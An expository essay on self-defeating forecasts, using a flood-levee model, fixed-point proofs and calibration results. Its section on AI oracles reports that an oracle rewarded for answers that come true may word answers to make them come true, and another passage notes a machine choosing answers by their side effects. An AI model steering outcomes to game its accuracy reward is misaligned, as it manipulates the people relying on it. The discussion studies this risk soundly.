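# Self-defeating forecasts and the absence of stable warnings

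## What is a self-defeating forecast?

A self-defeating forecast is a forecast that becomes inaccurate because people respond to it. It is usually a warning. People hear that a disaster is likely and take precautions that prevent it. Philosophers, sociologists and economists have written about such forecasts since the nineteenth century. Machine-learning researchers took up the subject much later and call it performative prediction, meaning prediction that influences what it predicts.

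Suppose a town on a river has a 0.8 probability of flooding this spring if nobody acts. This is the unheeded risk, *a*. If the town reinforces its levee, the probability drops to 0.1, the residual risk, *b*. The work is expensive, so the town does it only when the published probability of a flood is at least *t*, the action threshold. For now, *t* is 0.5, and a hydrologist who knows all of these numbers has to publish a forecast.

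If she publishes 0.8, the town reinforces the levee and the true probability becomes 0.1. If she publishes 0.1, the town does nothing and the true probability is 0.8. Both forecasts are off by 0.7, though the town probably floods only after the second. Numbers in between are also wrong, because the true probability is either 0.8 or 0.1, depending on which side of the threshold her forecast falls.

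The response function, *r*(*p*), puts this in one line. It gives the true probability of the event once someone has published the forecast *p* and people have reacted to it. For the town:

*r*(*p*) = 0.8 if *p* < *t*, and *r*(*p*) = 0.1 if *p* ≥ *t*.

A stable forecast, which mathematicians would call a fixed point, is a forecast that is still accurate after people respond to it, so that *r*(*p*) = *p*. A stable warning is a stable forecast that leads people to take preventive action. A town with a threshold of 0.9 has a stable forecast but no stable warning, because it does not reinforce the levee when the forecast is 0.8, and the risk stays at 0.8. A town with a threshold of 0.05 reinforces the levee when the forecast is 0.1, and the risk is then exactly 0.1, so 0.1 is a stable warning. A town with a threshold above 0.1 and up to 0.8 has no stable forecast. This is because the town's response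 jumps at the threshold, whereas a response function without jumps always has at least one fixed point.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) likewise defines a correct forecast as one that matches the outcomes its publication leads to. In its simplified Covid-19 example, policymakers impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many infections exceeds one half, and many infections follow exactly when they don't impose it. The true probability of many infections is therefore 0 after a forecast above one half and 1 after any other forecast, so no forecast is correct. This is the flood example with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.

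### Nineveh and the price of wheat

The oldest well-known case is in the Bible. In the chapter *Jonah Goes to Nineveh* in the English Standard Version, the prophet walks into the city and calls out, "Yet forty days, and Nineveh shall be overthrown!" The people believe him, fast and put on sackcloth, and God relents and spares them. In *Statistics as Applied to Human Action*, the Victorian logician John Venn likened Jonah's position to that of anyone who publishes predictions about human conduct.

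The stock example in modern philosophy is an agricultural forecast. An economist predicts an oversupply of wheat and a sharp fall in its price. Growers believe the forecast and switch so much land to other uses that the oversupply never appears, and the price perhaps rises a little. The example was already common when the philosopher Roger Buck retold it in a 1963 paper. *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel, 2026) quotes his version at length.

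In both stories the forecast fails because the people it concerns believe it. Jonah's hearers want to prevent the event he predicts. The growers don't have to care about the total supply of wheat, and each may only be trying to avoid selling into a bad market. A forecast can therefore defeat itself even if nobody tries to prevent what it describes.

### False alarms, heeded warnings and self-fulfilling forecasts

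Suppose the hydrologist publishes a flood probability of 0.8, the town reinforces the levee, and the spring passes without a flood. Someone will say that the town wasted its money. Perhaps it did. The hydrologist may have misread her gauges, and if the river was never likely to rise, the old levee would have been enough. But the absence of a flood is equally consistent with the possibility that her forecast was right and the town prevented the flood by acting on it.

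Her forecast of 0.8 was exactly right as a counterfactual forecast, which says what would happen if nobody learned of the forecast, but badly wrong as a statement of how likely the flood was after publication. She could also have published a conditional forecast, which is a set of forecasts, one for each action people might take. Hers would have been 0.8 if the town leaves the levee alone and 0.1 if the town reinforces it. Boeken and colleagues give the climate projections of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as a real example, since these state future temperatures separately for various scenarios of air pollution.

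A heeded warning defeats itself, whereas a false alarm was inaccurate before anybody heard it. Formal definitions can blur this distinction. Boeken and colleagues describe a self-defeating prophecy as a forecast that causes itself to be incorrect, but their formal condition requires only that the forecast differ from the true probability after publication. A forecast that was wrong from the start can also meet that condition. If the hydrologist publishes 0.3 in the town with a threshold of 0.5, nobody reacts and the risk stays at 0.8, so her forecast meets the condition even though publishing it didn't make it wrong.

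The town cannot tell from the dry spring alone which kind of warning it had. The hydrologist put the risk of a flood at 0.8 if the town did nothing. Suppose a sceptic put it at 0.2. If the town had done nothing and stayed dry, the evidence would have favoured the sceptic by four to one, because a dry spring had a probability of 0.8 on the sceptic's view and 0.2 on the hydrologist's. But the town reinforced the levee. If both agree that this lowers the risk to 0.1, a dry spring has a probability of 0.9 on either view, so it is not evidence for either estimate.

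Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, analyses this loss of evidence more generally. If publication completely determines whether the predicted event occurs, the outcome does not test the theory behind the prediction. If publication only shifts the odds, the outcome can become weaker evidence, stronger evidence, or evidence for the opposite conclusion. Kopec gives the example of an election with three voters who would otherwise toss coins. An analyst predicts that candidate X will win, based on the hypothesis that one particular voter will back X. If the prediction stays private, a win for X favours the hypothesis by three to one. If the analyst announces it, the ratio becomes 2, 3/4 or 4, depending on how the announcement affects the voters. At 3/4, a win for X is evidence against the hypothesis. An analyst who publishes a prediction and later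 checks the result may therefore misjudge whether it supports the hypothesis or counts against it.

Kopec, whose terms differ slightly from those used for the flood, calls a prediction weakly self-frustrating if publishing it makes the predicted event less likely. The nervous town's forecast of 0.1 is weakly self-frustrating because publishing it lowers the risk from 0.8 to 0.1, but it is also accurate. A forecast can therefore lower the risk without becoming false, as a stable warning does.

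Buck defined such predictions counterfactually, as those whose truth or falsity would have been different had their publicity been different. Harel objects that scientists cannot observe what would have happened, and proposes comparing the forecast with the same theory's earlier predictions of the same variable. If the earlier predictions came true, and the later one failed after people believed it and changed their behaviour, there is empirical evidence that their response caused the failure. The hydrologist, for example, would look at how her model did in past springs. This seems a sensible check where a model has such a record, but it helps much less with disasters that have never happened before, which are often the ones people most want to be warned about.

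Buck also required something abnormal or unexpected about the publicity or its consequences. That condition suits the wheat economist, who presumably didn't mean to move the market, but it fits flood warnings poorly because everybody involved expects them to make people act. The definition at the head of this section has no such requirement, so it includes deliberate warnings.

A forecast can also be self-fulfilling, meaning that it becomes accurate because people respond to it. Suppose the levee was sound and the true risk small, but the published figure of 0.8 frightened the maintenance crew into leaving town, and the levee then failed because no one was there to repair it. An outsider would think the town had foolishly ignored a correct warning. The hydrologist would get credit for foresight even though her forecast had helped cause the flood.

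### Where the vocabulary comes from

*The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, by the sociologist Robert Merton (1948), made that last pattern famous with a parable about a bank. In 1932 the Last National Bank is solvent and well run. A rumour of insolvency spreads, depositors queue to withdraw their savings, and the withdrawals ruin the bank. Merton defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as one that is false at the start but causes the behaviour that makes it true. He was especially interested in how the prophet can then wrongly cite the outcome as proof of having been right all along. Most of the essay applies the idea to racial prejudice. White unionists excluded Black workers from their unions as strikebreakers, which left many of those workers with few ways to find a job other than strikebreaking.

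Merton's essay discusses self-defeating forecasts in only one footnote. He calls them "suicidal prophecies", says that they change behaviour so that the prediction fails, and sets them aside with a reference to his 1936 article. The essay popularised the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy", but Merton didn't coin it. Fred Shapiro had found it in the London *Times* of 1867, and Goranson (2007) replied in *Antedatings in The Yale Book of Quotations* with an example from an American literary magazine of 1854.

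Other names have since come into use. Philosophers after Buck, including Kopec, mostly wrote of "reflexive predictions", while some writers on economics prefer "reflexivity" or "performativity". Harel argues for "reactivity" because the central issue, in Harel's view, is how agents react to what they have come to believe. The choice of word matters less than whether a writer means that publication changed the probability of the event or that it made the forecast inaccurate. The literature does not always distinguish the two.

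### Oracles and the reward for accuracy

In writing on AI safety, an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) models one as an agent that can only display text on a screen. Oracles are attractive partly because they leave decisions to people. After the system tells the town about the river, for example, the town still decides what to do about the levee.

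People have always consulted forecasters about disasters, and they have the same obvious reason to ask a forecasting system about them. The economist Ludwig von Mises remarked in *The Ultimate Foundation of Economic Science* (Mises Institute edition) that people often listen to soothsayers because they want to avoid the events foretold. If they succeed, the forecast may prove mistaken.

Holtman points out that if developers program an oracle to give whichever answer is most likely to come true, and leave it free to choose its wording, it may well choose wording that makes the answer come true. This is usually unwelcome. When people ask about potential risks, Holtman writes, they want predictions that turn into "self-negating prophecies". Rewarding an oracle for answers that come true therefore favours the wrong answers to these high-stakes questions.

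A forecast can be both accurate and useful. In the nervous town, the forecast of 0.1 is accurate and also gets the levee reinforced. When there is no stable warning, no forecast can do both. In the town with a threshold of 0.5, for example, any forecast high enough to get the levee reinforced is too high to be accurate once the levee has been reinforced.

How much accuracy does a warning cost? That depends on how one scores it. The standard tool is a proper scoring rule: a way of scoring probabilities under which honesty is the best policy, provided the forecast does not affect the outcome. The best-known example is the Brier loss, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If the forecast is *p* and the true probability is *q*, then with probability *q* the loss is (1 − *p*)², and with probability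 1 − *q* it is *p*². Averaging the two and rearranging gives the expected Brier loss:

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The first term on the right is the penalty for missing the true probability, and it is zero when *p* = *q*. The second term measures how unpredictable the event is. It is zero when the event is certain to happen or certain not to, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the event has a 50% chance of happening. A forecaster who cannot influence the event cannot change the second term, so her best policy is to make the first term zero by reporting what she believes.

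If a town never hears the hydrologist's forecast of 0.8, the true probability stays at 0.8 and her expected loss is 0 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Any other forecast would have given her a higher expected loss. If the town with a threshold of 0.5 hears the same forecast, it reinforces the levee, *q* falls to 0.1, and her expected loss is (0.8 − 0.1)² + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. That is more than twice the expected loss of 0.25 for a person who knows nothing and answers 0.5 to every question, even though the hydrologist knew everything there was to know about the river and probably saved the town.

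The definition of a proper scoring rule assumes that the forecast does not affect the event, and here that assumption fails. According to Boeken and colleagues, most work on scoring rules makes this assumption, and a 1956 paper by John McCarthy states it outright. Once the town listens, *q* depends on the forecast and becomes *r*(*p*), so the forecaster's choice of *p* changes both terms of the loss. An oracle trained on that loss therefore has a reason to consider what its answer will do as well as whether it is honest.

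A long track record doesn't solve this problem. Forecasters often judge one another by calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies over many forecasts. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.8 on a hundred occasions, it happens about eighty times. If the hydrologist warns a hundred towns like this one, about ten of them flood. An auditor who looked only at her forecasts and the floods would conclude that she greatly exaggerates the risk. To learn anything about her skill, the auditor would also need to know how many towns had reinforced their levees.

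## Is there always a forecast that stays true once it is published?

In 1928 the Austrian economist Oskar Morgenstern published a book arguing that accurate public forecasts of the economy are impossible. He had written it at Harvard, where the Harvard Economic Service was trying to predict the business cycle from charts called the ABC curves. Friedman (2014), in *Fortune Tellers*, describes two of his objections. The first was that an economy is too complex to show the regular patterns the forecasters were looking for. The second was that any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure", which would apply even to forecasters who understood the economy perfectly.

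Morgenstern used the example of Sherlock Holmes running from Professor Moriarty. Holmes can take the train to Dover or get off at a station on the way. If Moriarty expects him at Dover, Holmes should get off early. But Moriarty can work that out and wait at the earlier station, in which case Holmes should go to Dover, and so on without end. Morgenstern thought the problem was worse in an economy, because many more than two people are guessing about one another.

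The hydrologist in the town with a threshold of 0.5 also never reaches a forecast that would stay true once published. Each time she corrects her forecast for the town's reaction, it changes from 0.8 to 0.1 or back again.

### The proof that a stable forecast exists

In 1954, however, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved that an accurate public forecast always exists under conditions that they thought the social world normally meets. Herbert Simon published a similar proof for election forecasts the same year.

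*A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) describes their example, the market for an ordinary commodity. The price depends on how much suppliers produce, which depends on the price they expect, which depends on the published forecast. The actual price is therefore a function of the forecast, and a forecast is accurate if this function returns it unchanged. The function corresponds to *r*(*p*) in the flood example.

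Grunberg and Modigliani's proof that some forecast stays true once published needs two conditions. The price must have a lower and an upper limit, and it must depend continuously on the forecast, so that a small enough change in the forecast changes the price by as little as one likes. Probabilities meet the first condition because they lie between 0 and 1. For a single probability, the proof takes only a few lines.

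Let *r* be any continuous response function from [0, 1] to [0, 1], and let *d*(*p*) = *r*(*p*) − *p*, the amount by which the true probability exceeds the published one. A forecast of 0 cannot be too high, so *d*(0) ≥ 0, and a forecast of 1 cannot be too low, so *d*(1) ≤ 0. Since *d* is continuous, it must equal zero at some *p*, where *r*(*p*) = *p*. On a graph, the curve of *r* starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it, so it must meet the diagonal somewhere.

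Grunberg and Modigliani used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to extend the same result to forecasts of several quantities at once, such as the prices of many goods.

To apply the proof to the flood, suppose the town council no longer has a fixed threshold. Its vote is uncertain, and the probability that it votes to reinforce the levee equals the published probability of a flood. After a forecast of 0.6, for example, there is a 60% chance that the work goes ahead. The response function is then

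*r*(*p*) = 0.8(1 − *p*) + 0.1*p* = 0.8 − 0.7*p*.

Setting this equal to *p* gives 1.7*p* = 0.8, so the stable forecast is 8/17, or about 0.47. If the hydrologist publishes 0.47, the true probability of a flood is 0.47.

The accurate forecast still leaves the town with a flood risk of almost one half, because the council reinforces the levee less than half the time. Reinforcing it would always reduce the risk to 0.1. If the hydrologist published 0.8 instead, the risk would be 0.24, and if she published 1, it would be 0.1. Both forecasts would be false, but either would leave the town safer than the accurate one. Grunberg and Modigliani proved only that an accurate public forecast exists, not that anyone should want it published.

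When higher forecasts never lead to higher risk, *d*(*p*) falls steadily as *p* rises and can be zero only once, so the hydrologist cannot look for a better stable forecast. Self-fulfilling forecasts can allow more than one. In Merton's story of the bank, a forecast that it will survive and a forecast that it will fail can each come true if depositors believe it. Palacio-Vera calls people who do what they expect others to do "trackers", and finds that in a group made up entirely of trackers a whole range of forecasts would come true if fully believed. A forecaster there has some choice about which of them to publish.

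### Finding the stable forecast

Suppose the hydrologist facing the uncertain council tries Morgenstern's regress. She begins with 0.8 and works out that publishing it would make the risk 0.24. Publishing 0.24 would make the risk about 0.63, and publishing that would make it about 0.36. The next values are 0.55 and 0.42. Each revision reduces the distance to 0.47 by 30%, so in this case the regress, though endless, converges to the forecast that stays true once published.

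Grunberg and Modigliani's proof that accurate public forecasts are possible doesn't need the series of corrected forecasts to converge. The philosopher Roger Buck thought the theorem was about convergence, and argued that such forecasts are possible provided that the series converges. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965) replied in *Reflexive Prediction* that he had misunderstood them.

A stable forecast can exist even if repeated correction never reaches it, as happens when the council's response is steeper. Suppose the council never acts on a forecast of 0.4 or less, always acts on a forecast of 0.5 or more, and has a chance of acting that rises evenly from 0 to 1 in between. The risk then falls from 0.8 to 0.1 as the forecast goes from 0.4 to 0.5. Because the risk is a continuous function of the forecast, there must be a stable forecast. It is 0.45, where the council acts half the time and the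 risk is the average of 0.8 and 0.1. But if the hydrologist starts at 0.8 and keeps correcting her forecast to match the resulting risk, she alternates between 0.1 and 0.8 forever. To find 0.45, she has to solve *r*(*p*) = *p* directly.

She needs to know *r* to do that. Harel quotes Grunberg and Modigliani's argument that she does know it. Anyone who can predict a price privately, they reasoned, must already know how suppliers form their expectations and act on them, and can therefore work out how suppliers would react to a published forecast. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the difficulty of social forecasting lies almost entirely in making the private forecast.

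A hydrologist who knows exactly how the council behaves when it is worried may still be unable to find the stable forecast, because she might not know how much the council trusts her. Palacio-Vera raises this problem for the market model, where the accurate forecast differs with each degree of trust suppliers might have, and concludes that forecasters may never find it even though it exists. In the flood example, if the council only half believes the hydrologist, so that it acts with probability *p*/2 after a forecast of *p*, the stable forecast rises from 0.47 to about 0.59. If she publishes 0.47 in the mistaken belief that the council trusts her fully, the true risk is about 0.64.

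Harel raises a harder case, in which people respond to a forecast by inventing something. A physicist correctly calculates that an asteroid will hit the Earth in 100 days and that no existing technology can stop it. An engineer hears the news and invents a technology that can. Harel concludes that true public predictions are impossible when people respond in ways nobody could have foreseen, because nobody can then write down the response function. A forecaster who deals in probabilities could estimate the chance that someone will find a solution, but she would have little to base the estimate on, and any error in it would carry over into her forecast.

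In one model, a forecast can eventually prove right even if the forecaster doesn't know how far people will believe it. Palacio-Vera models drivers who choose between two routes, avoid whichever they expect to be crowded, and adjust their expectations after each trip. If they correct only part of their last error, the swings in traffic shrink until it settles at a level that depends only on the drivers' preferences. A forecast of that level made at the start turns out to be right in the end, even if most drivers doubted it. If drivers correct the whole error every time, the swings never die out. Traffic has time to settle because commuters make the same choice every morning, whereas a town decides only once what to do about this spring's flood.

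### What a threshold does

The proof fails if *r* jumps, as it does in the original flood example. There, no forecast is stable if the action threshold *t* is above 0.1 but no higher than 0.8. More generally, for any unheeded risk *a* and smaller residual risk *b*, a stable forecast exists only if *t* > *a* or *t* ≤ *b*, and a stable warning exists only if *t* ≤ *b*.

A town might set its threshold by comparing the cost of reinforcing its levee with the damage it expects the work to prevent. Suppose a flood would do $100 million of damage. The town takes the published figure as the risk it faces if it does nothing, and it knows that reinforcing the levee removes seven eighths of that risk, for example by lowering it from 0.8 to 0.1. After a forecast of *p*, the town expects the work to save 7/8 × *p* × $100 million. It acts if this is at least the cost of the work, so its threshold is the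 cost divided by $87.5 million. Work costing $43.75 million gives the threshold of 0.5.

| Action threshold | Cost of the work | Stable forecast | Stable warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| *t* ≤ 0.1 | up to $8.75 million | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 < *t* ≤ 0.8 | above $8.75 million, up to $70 million | none | none |
| *t* > 0.8 | above $70 million | 0.8 | none |

At the true unheeded risk of 0.8, the work saves $70 million in expected damage, so it is worth doing at any cost below that. But an accurate forecast will get the town to do it only if it costs $8.75 million or less. Stable warnings exist for precautions cheap enough that the town would take them against a risk of 0.1. Morgenstern was right about more expensive precautions that are still well worth taking.

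### Do people's responses really jump?

Grunberg and Modigliani's theorem applies only when the response to a forecast is continuous, and some responses are not. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives an example from education. School counsellors often give extra attention to students whose predicted probability of success is below a fixed cut-off. A tiny change in the prediction can therefore determine whether a student gets help, and that help can change the student's outcome.

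Philosophers and mathematicians have mostly argued about elections. In 1982 the mathematician Karl Egil Aubert objected that Simon had treated vote shares as continuous when they are not. Harel illustrates this with a town of ten voters and two candidates. A candidate's share can take only eleven values (0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%), so the response function cannot pass smoothly through values in between, such as 25%. Øfsti and Østerberg (1982), in *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem*, also argued that Simon had misused Brouwer's theorem. They noted, among other points, that newspapers report a forecast of 42.8752% as 43%, and that readers would treat the two figures as the same anyway, so voters respond to a limited set of round numbers.

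Simon answered his critics in the same volume of the journal *Inquiry* and returned to the question fifteen years later in *On the possibility of accurate public prediction* (Simon, 1997). The debate continued in 1998, when the cosmologist John Barrow defended his book *Impossibility* in a letter to *Times Higher Education*, writing that the Brouwer theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices".

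Barrow's statement is too sweeping. A choice is discrete, but the probability that someone makes it can vary continuously, as it does for the uncertain council, which has a stable forecast of 0.47. Large groups can also come close to a continuous response even when every member has a sharp threshold. Suppose a hundred households each protect their own house, and the hydrologist forecasts the share of houses that will flood. If every household has a different threshold, the expected share falls in a hundred steps of 0.007 as the forecast rises. There may be no exactly correct forecast, but there is always one within 0.007 of the expected share it produces. Similarly, whole-number vote counts could matter a good deal in Harel's town of ten, but in a city of a million voters with varied thresholds, each step is one ten-thousandth of a percentage point.

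Rounding is similar. It does little harm where the response is gentle. Publishing 0.47 instead of 8/17 to the uncertain council makes the forecast wrong by about 0.001. Rounding does more harm with the steep council, which goes from never acting at 0.4 to always acting at 0.5. If the hydrologist has to round to the nearest tenth, she cannot publish the stable forecast of 0.45, and publishing 0.4 leads to a risk of 0.8 while publishing 0.5 leads to a risk of 0.1. Even with two decimal places, publishing 0.46 by mistake gives a true risk of 0.38. In practice, a very steep continuous response is hardly better than a jump.

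Large jumps can also occur in large groups if many people share a threshold. The sociologist Richard Henshel, whom Harel quotes, pointed to shops that charge $39.99 instead of $40. If the shopkeepers are right, many customers stop buying at the same round number, and demand drops suddenly there. Henshel suspected that no real case satisfies the assumptions of Grunberg and Modigliani's theorem.

Continuity guarantees a stable forecast, but a stable forecast can exist without it, so that claim goes too far as well. A jump can rule out a stable forecast only if it takes the response from one side of the line *r*(*p*) = *p* to the other. In the town with a threshold of 0.9, the response has a large jump, but 0.8 is still a stable forecast. Harel accepts that when the response is not continuous, one has to look at the particular case.

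Aubert objected more generally that Simon was trying to establish facts about society by pure mathematics. He added that the proof was unnecessary, since experience already shows that published election forecasts can come true. Øfsti and Østerberg similarly held that Simon's argument did not depend mainly on the mathematics. They seem right. The mathematics is sound, but it starts from an assumption about how people behave, and only evidence about people can support that assumption. The evidence is likely to be less favourable for disaster warnings than for economic forecasts. Thousands of wheat growers with different farms and debts will respond to a price forecast in slightly different ways, but the decision to reinforce a levee or evacuate a city often belongs to one authority, which either gives the order or doesn't.

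Even in a well-behaved economy, a forecast that stays true once published may not exist if it has to be right on average over many different situations. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) studied a model of trade under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

### Calibration without continuity

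Perdomo avoided the continuity problem by changing what counts as a good forecast. When no single number is stable, a forecaster can still choose at random among several, and may be able to make the errors cancel out. Game theorists also usually advise someone in Holmes's position to choose at random.

In Perdomo's setting the forecaster sees some facts *x* about a case, such as a patient's age and smoking history, and publishes a forecast *p*. The outcome *y* may depend on both *x* and *p* in any way at all. An auditor then checks the forecasts with a collection of tests. Each test *c* gives a weight to every combination of *x* and *p*, and the forecaster passes with an error of at most ε if

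|average of *c*(*x*, *p*) × (*y* − *p*)| ≤ ε.

A test that gives every forecast a weight of 1 checks only whether the average forecast matches the average outcome. A test that gives weight only to forecasts near 0.3 checks whether about 30% of those events happened. With enough tests of this kind, the auditor checks calibration, and tests that also select groups of cases check calibration within each group.

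The main result is that a forecaster can pass such tests without knowing how people respond and without assuming that their response is continuous. Perdomo derives this from a problem that looks harder, online calibration, in which a forecaster plays against an opponent over many rounds. Each round, the forecaster commits to a rule for making forecasts, and the opponent, who can see what the forecast will be, picks the outcome. Some algorithms keep the average error on every test small in the long run, whatever the opponent does. They therefore also work for a town that reacts to forecasts, which is a less hostile opponent than the worst they can handle.

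The remaining step turns the game into a single forecaster. Let the algorithm run for *n* rounds against real outcomes and keep all *n* of the rules it used. For each new case, pick one of these rules at random and publish its forecast. Perdomo proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error on every test in a finite collection *C* is at most

Regret(*n*)/*n* + 4√((log|*C*| + log(1/δ))/*n*),

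where |*C*| is the number of tests and Regret(*n*) is a limit on the total error the algorithm can build up in *n* rounds. The second term is there because the outcomes are partly a matter of luck.

One of the algorithms, K29, shows how this is possible. For each forecast *p* it might make next, it adds up its past errors, giving more weight to errors on similar forecasts. If the total, *S*(*p*), is positive, events have happened more often than similar forecasts implied. The algorithm looks for a *p* at which *S*(*p*) = 0, so that a new error in either direction does not reinforce the old ones. If *S*(1) is zero or positive, it can forecast 1, since the outcome cannot exceed 1 and any error will pull the total down. If *S*(0) is zero or negative, it can forecast 0 for the corresponding reason. Otherwise *S* is positive at 0 and negative at 1, and because it is continuous it must be zero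 somewhere between.

This applies the 1954 argument to the forecaster's own record. Grunberg and Modigliani needed people's responses to be continuous. K29 needs only a continuous measure of how similar two forecasts are, which its designer is free to choose. However, its guarantee covers only tests that are continuous in *p*, which treat two almost identical forecasts almost identically. An auditor can still find errors in the forecasts by using a test that sharply separates 0.300 from 0.299.

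The method also needs a lot of data. For K29 with ten tests and 95% confidence, Perdomo's formula gives a maximum error of about 0.12 after 10,000 rounds and about 0.012 after a million. The real errors may be much smaller. A school system or a hospital might collect that many cases, but a town that gets one flood forecast each spring could not.

Perdomo then shows that a forecaster can pass every such test and still be about as inaccurate as possible. Suppose the probability of an event after a forecast of *p* is

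*g*(*p*) = *p* + 0.01 if *p* ≤ 0.5, and *g*(*p*) = *p* − 0.01 if *p* > 0.5.

No single forecast is stable, because the event's actual probability always differs from the published forecast by 0.01. But suppose the forecaster tosses a coin to choose between publishing 0.5 and publishing a number very slightly above it. The actual probability is 0.01 higher than the forecast after 0.5 and 0.01 lower after the other number, so the errors cancel on average. As the two numbers get closer together, the error on every continuous test shrinks to zero.

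The event then happens about half the time, so the average squared error is about 0.25, the largest that any fixed forecast could produce in this example. A forecaster who always said 0 would make the event happen only 1% of the time and have an average squared error of 0.01. Always saying 1 would do equally well, because the event would then happen 99% of the time. The calibrated forecaster's error is 25 times as large, and their forecasts don't help at all to predict which events will happen.

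Perdomo explains the gap with two ideas from the literature on performative prediction. A forecasting rule is performatively stable if no alternative would have had a smaller error on the outcomes that the published rule led to. It is performatively optimal if no alternative would have a smaller error on the outcomes that publishing the alternative would lead to. Perdomo proves that forecasters who pass the right calibration tests are stable, to within a small margin. In the example, they are still far from optimal. A forecast of 0 would have made the events rare, but nobody could see this by looking only at the events that followed forecasts of about 0.5.

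Perdomo concludes that good forecasters should steer outcomes as well as predict them. But squared error is a poor guide to which outcomes to steer toward. In the example, forecasts of 0 and 1 are equally accurate, but if the event is a disaster, one forecast nearly always prevents it and the other nearly always causes it. Perdomo recognises that forecasters may need a different loss function that also accounts for which outcomes people want.

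### A calibrated forecaster for the flood

The same device works in the original flood town. Let its threshold be 0.3, so that there is no stable forecast. The hydrologist publishes 0.30 five times in seven, chosen at random, and a figure just under 0.30, say 0.299, the other two times. After 0.30 the town reinforces the levee and the risk is 0.1. After 0.299 it does nothing and the risk is 0.8. The overall flood rate is

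5/7 × 0.1 + 2/7 × 0.8 = 0.3.

Over 70 springs, the forecaster would publish 0.30 about 50 times, and a flood would follow about 5 of those forecasts. She would publish 0.299 about 20 times, and a flood would follow about 16 of those. That makes about 21 floods in total, or 30% of springs. An auditor who rounds her forecasts to two decimal places would see 0.30 every time and find her perfectly calibrated.

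All of those forecasts were badly wrong. The figure of 0.30 was three times the true risk, and 0.299 was far less than half of it. Only the average is right, because five errors of 0.2 in one direction cancel two errors of 0.5 in the other. An auditor who looked at the third decimal place would see that the town flooded after 10% of the 0.30 forecasts and 80% of the 0.299 forecasts.

Suppose she gave up on calibration and published 0.30 every spring. The town would always reinforce the levee, and there would be about 7 floods in 70 springs, instead of 21 with the randomised forecasts. Her forecasts would also be more accurate, with an expected Brier loss of 0.13 instead of about 0.21. Randomising is worse for the town, and its only advantage is that the flood rate matches her average forecast.

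For other thresholds between 0.1 and 0.8 the proportions change, but the flood rate always equals the threshold. In the town with a threshold of 0.5, she would publish 0.50 three times in seven, and there would be a flood in half of all springs. To make her average forecast match the flood rate, she has to withhold the warning often enough to keep that rate at the highest level the town will tolerate.

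This may not work for long. Once people notice that a forecast of 0.299 means an 80% chance of a flood, they have good reason to reinforce the levee when they see that forecast. Their threshold is then no longer 0.3, and the hydrologist has to work out a new pair of numbers.

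## Can a predictor know what is coming and be unable to say it?

A counterpredictive device is a machine that takes in a prediction of its next move and does the opposite. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box that flashes a red light when given the prediction "green" and a green light when given "red". A few lines of code would be enough to build one. The box resembles a town that is certain to flood without a warning and certain to stay dry with one.

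The box does the opposite of any prediction it reads, so no prediction it reads can be true. But anyone who sees the prediction go in knows what the box will do. If the prediction is "green", a bystander can write "red" on a second slip, seal it in an envelope so the box can't read it, and be right every time.

The hydrologist in the town with a threshold of 0.5 is in the same position. Once she has published 0.8, the true risk is 0.1. She can write that in her diary or tell a friend abroad, but publishing it would make it false. So a predictor can know what is coming and be unable to tell the people whose response determines it. Philosophers disagree about how far the problem extends, and some have argued that even the sealed envelope can fail.

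### The perfect predictor and the box

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew the laws of nature and the position and motion of every particle, and could therefore calculate the whole future. Ismael asks what would happen if this intelligence had to show its prediction to the box. The puzzle has four premises:

1. In a deterministic universe, the laws and the complete state of the universe at one time fix everything that happens later.
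2. A predictor inside the universe could in principle know that complete state and calculate the box's next flash from it.
3. Someone in such a universe could build the box and feed it the prediction.
4. The box always does the opposite of what it reads.

Together these premises imply that the prediction is both right and wrong. Ismael keeps determinism and the box, but rejects the premise that a predictor inside the universe could know its complete state. However many past events the predictor has recorded, Newton's laws allow for something else it has not recorded, such as a distant body whose pull changes what happens next. Relativity strengthens the argument, because nothing travels faster than light, and light from the Sun takes about eight minutes to reach the Earth. What happens on the Sun now can affect the Earth in eight minutes, and nobody on Earth can find out about it sooner.

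That explains why determinism doesn't guarantee a perfect predictor, but a hydrologist doesn't need to know the complete state of the universe. The other half of Ismael's answer applies more directly to the hydrologist. Even a predictor who has all the other information must know what she is going to predict, because her prediction is one of the causes of the outcome. Once she works out what she will predict, she has a reason to change her prediction, which changes the outcome again. Ismael adds that this interference hardly matters for the tides in New Zealand but is very disruptive in social life.

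When a prediction affects what it predicts, the predictor can also have too much freedom. If someone asks a machine "What answer are you about to display?", any answer it displays will be true. Ismael notes that the machine could therefore choose an answer based on its side effects.

Syrakos (2024), in *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability*, argues that the puzzle has no bearing on determinism. On this view, the puzzle comes from mixing mental notions, such as prediction, with physical ones, and shows only the obvious fact that nobody can predict something while acting to disprove the prediction. Ismael had expected this kind of objection and answered that the puzzle can be stated without the word "prediction", because it arises whenever a system built to prevent an event receives information sufficient to fix that event. The dispute matters more for physics than for forecasting, because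 the fact Syrakos calls obvious is enough to stop the hydrologist from publishing a true forecast.

### Does secrecy always save the prediction?

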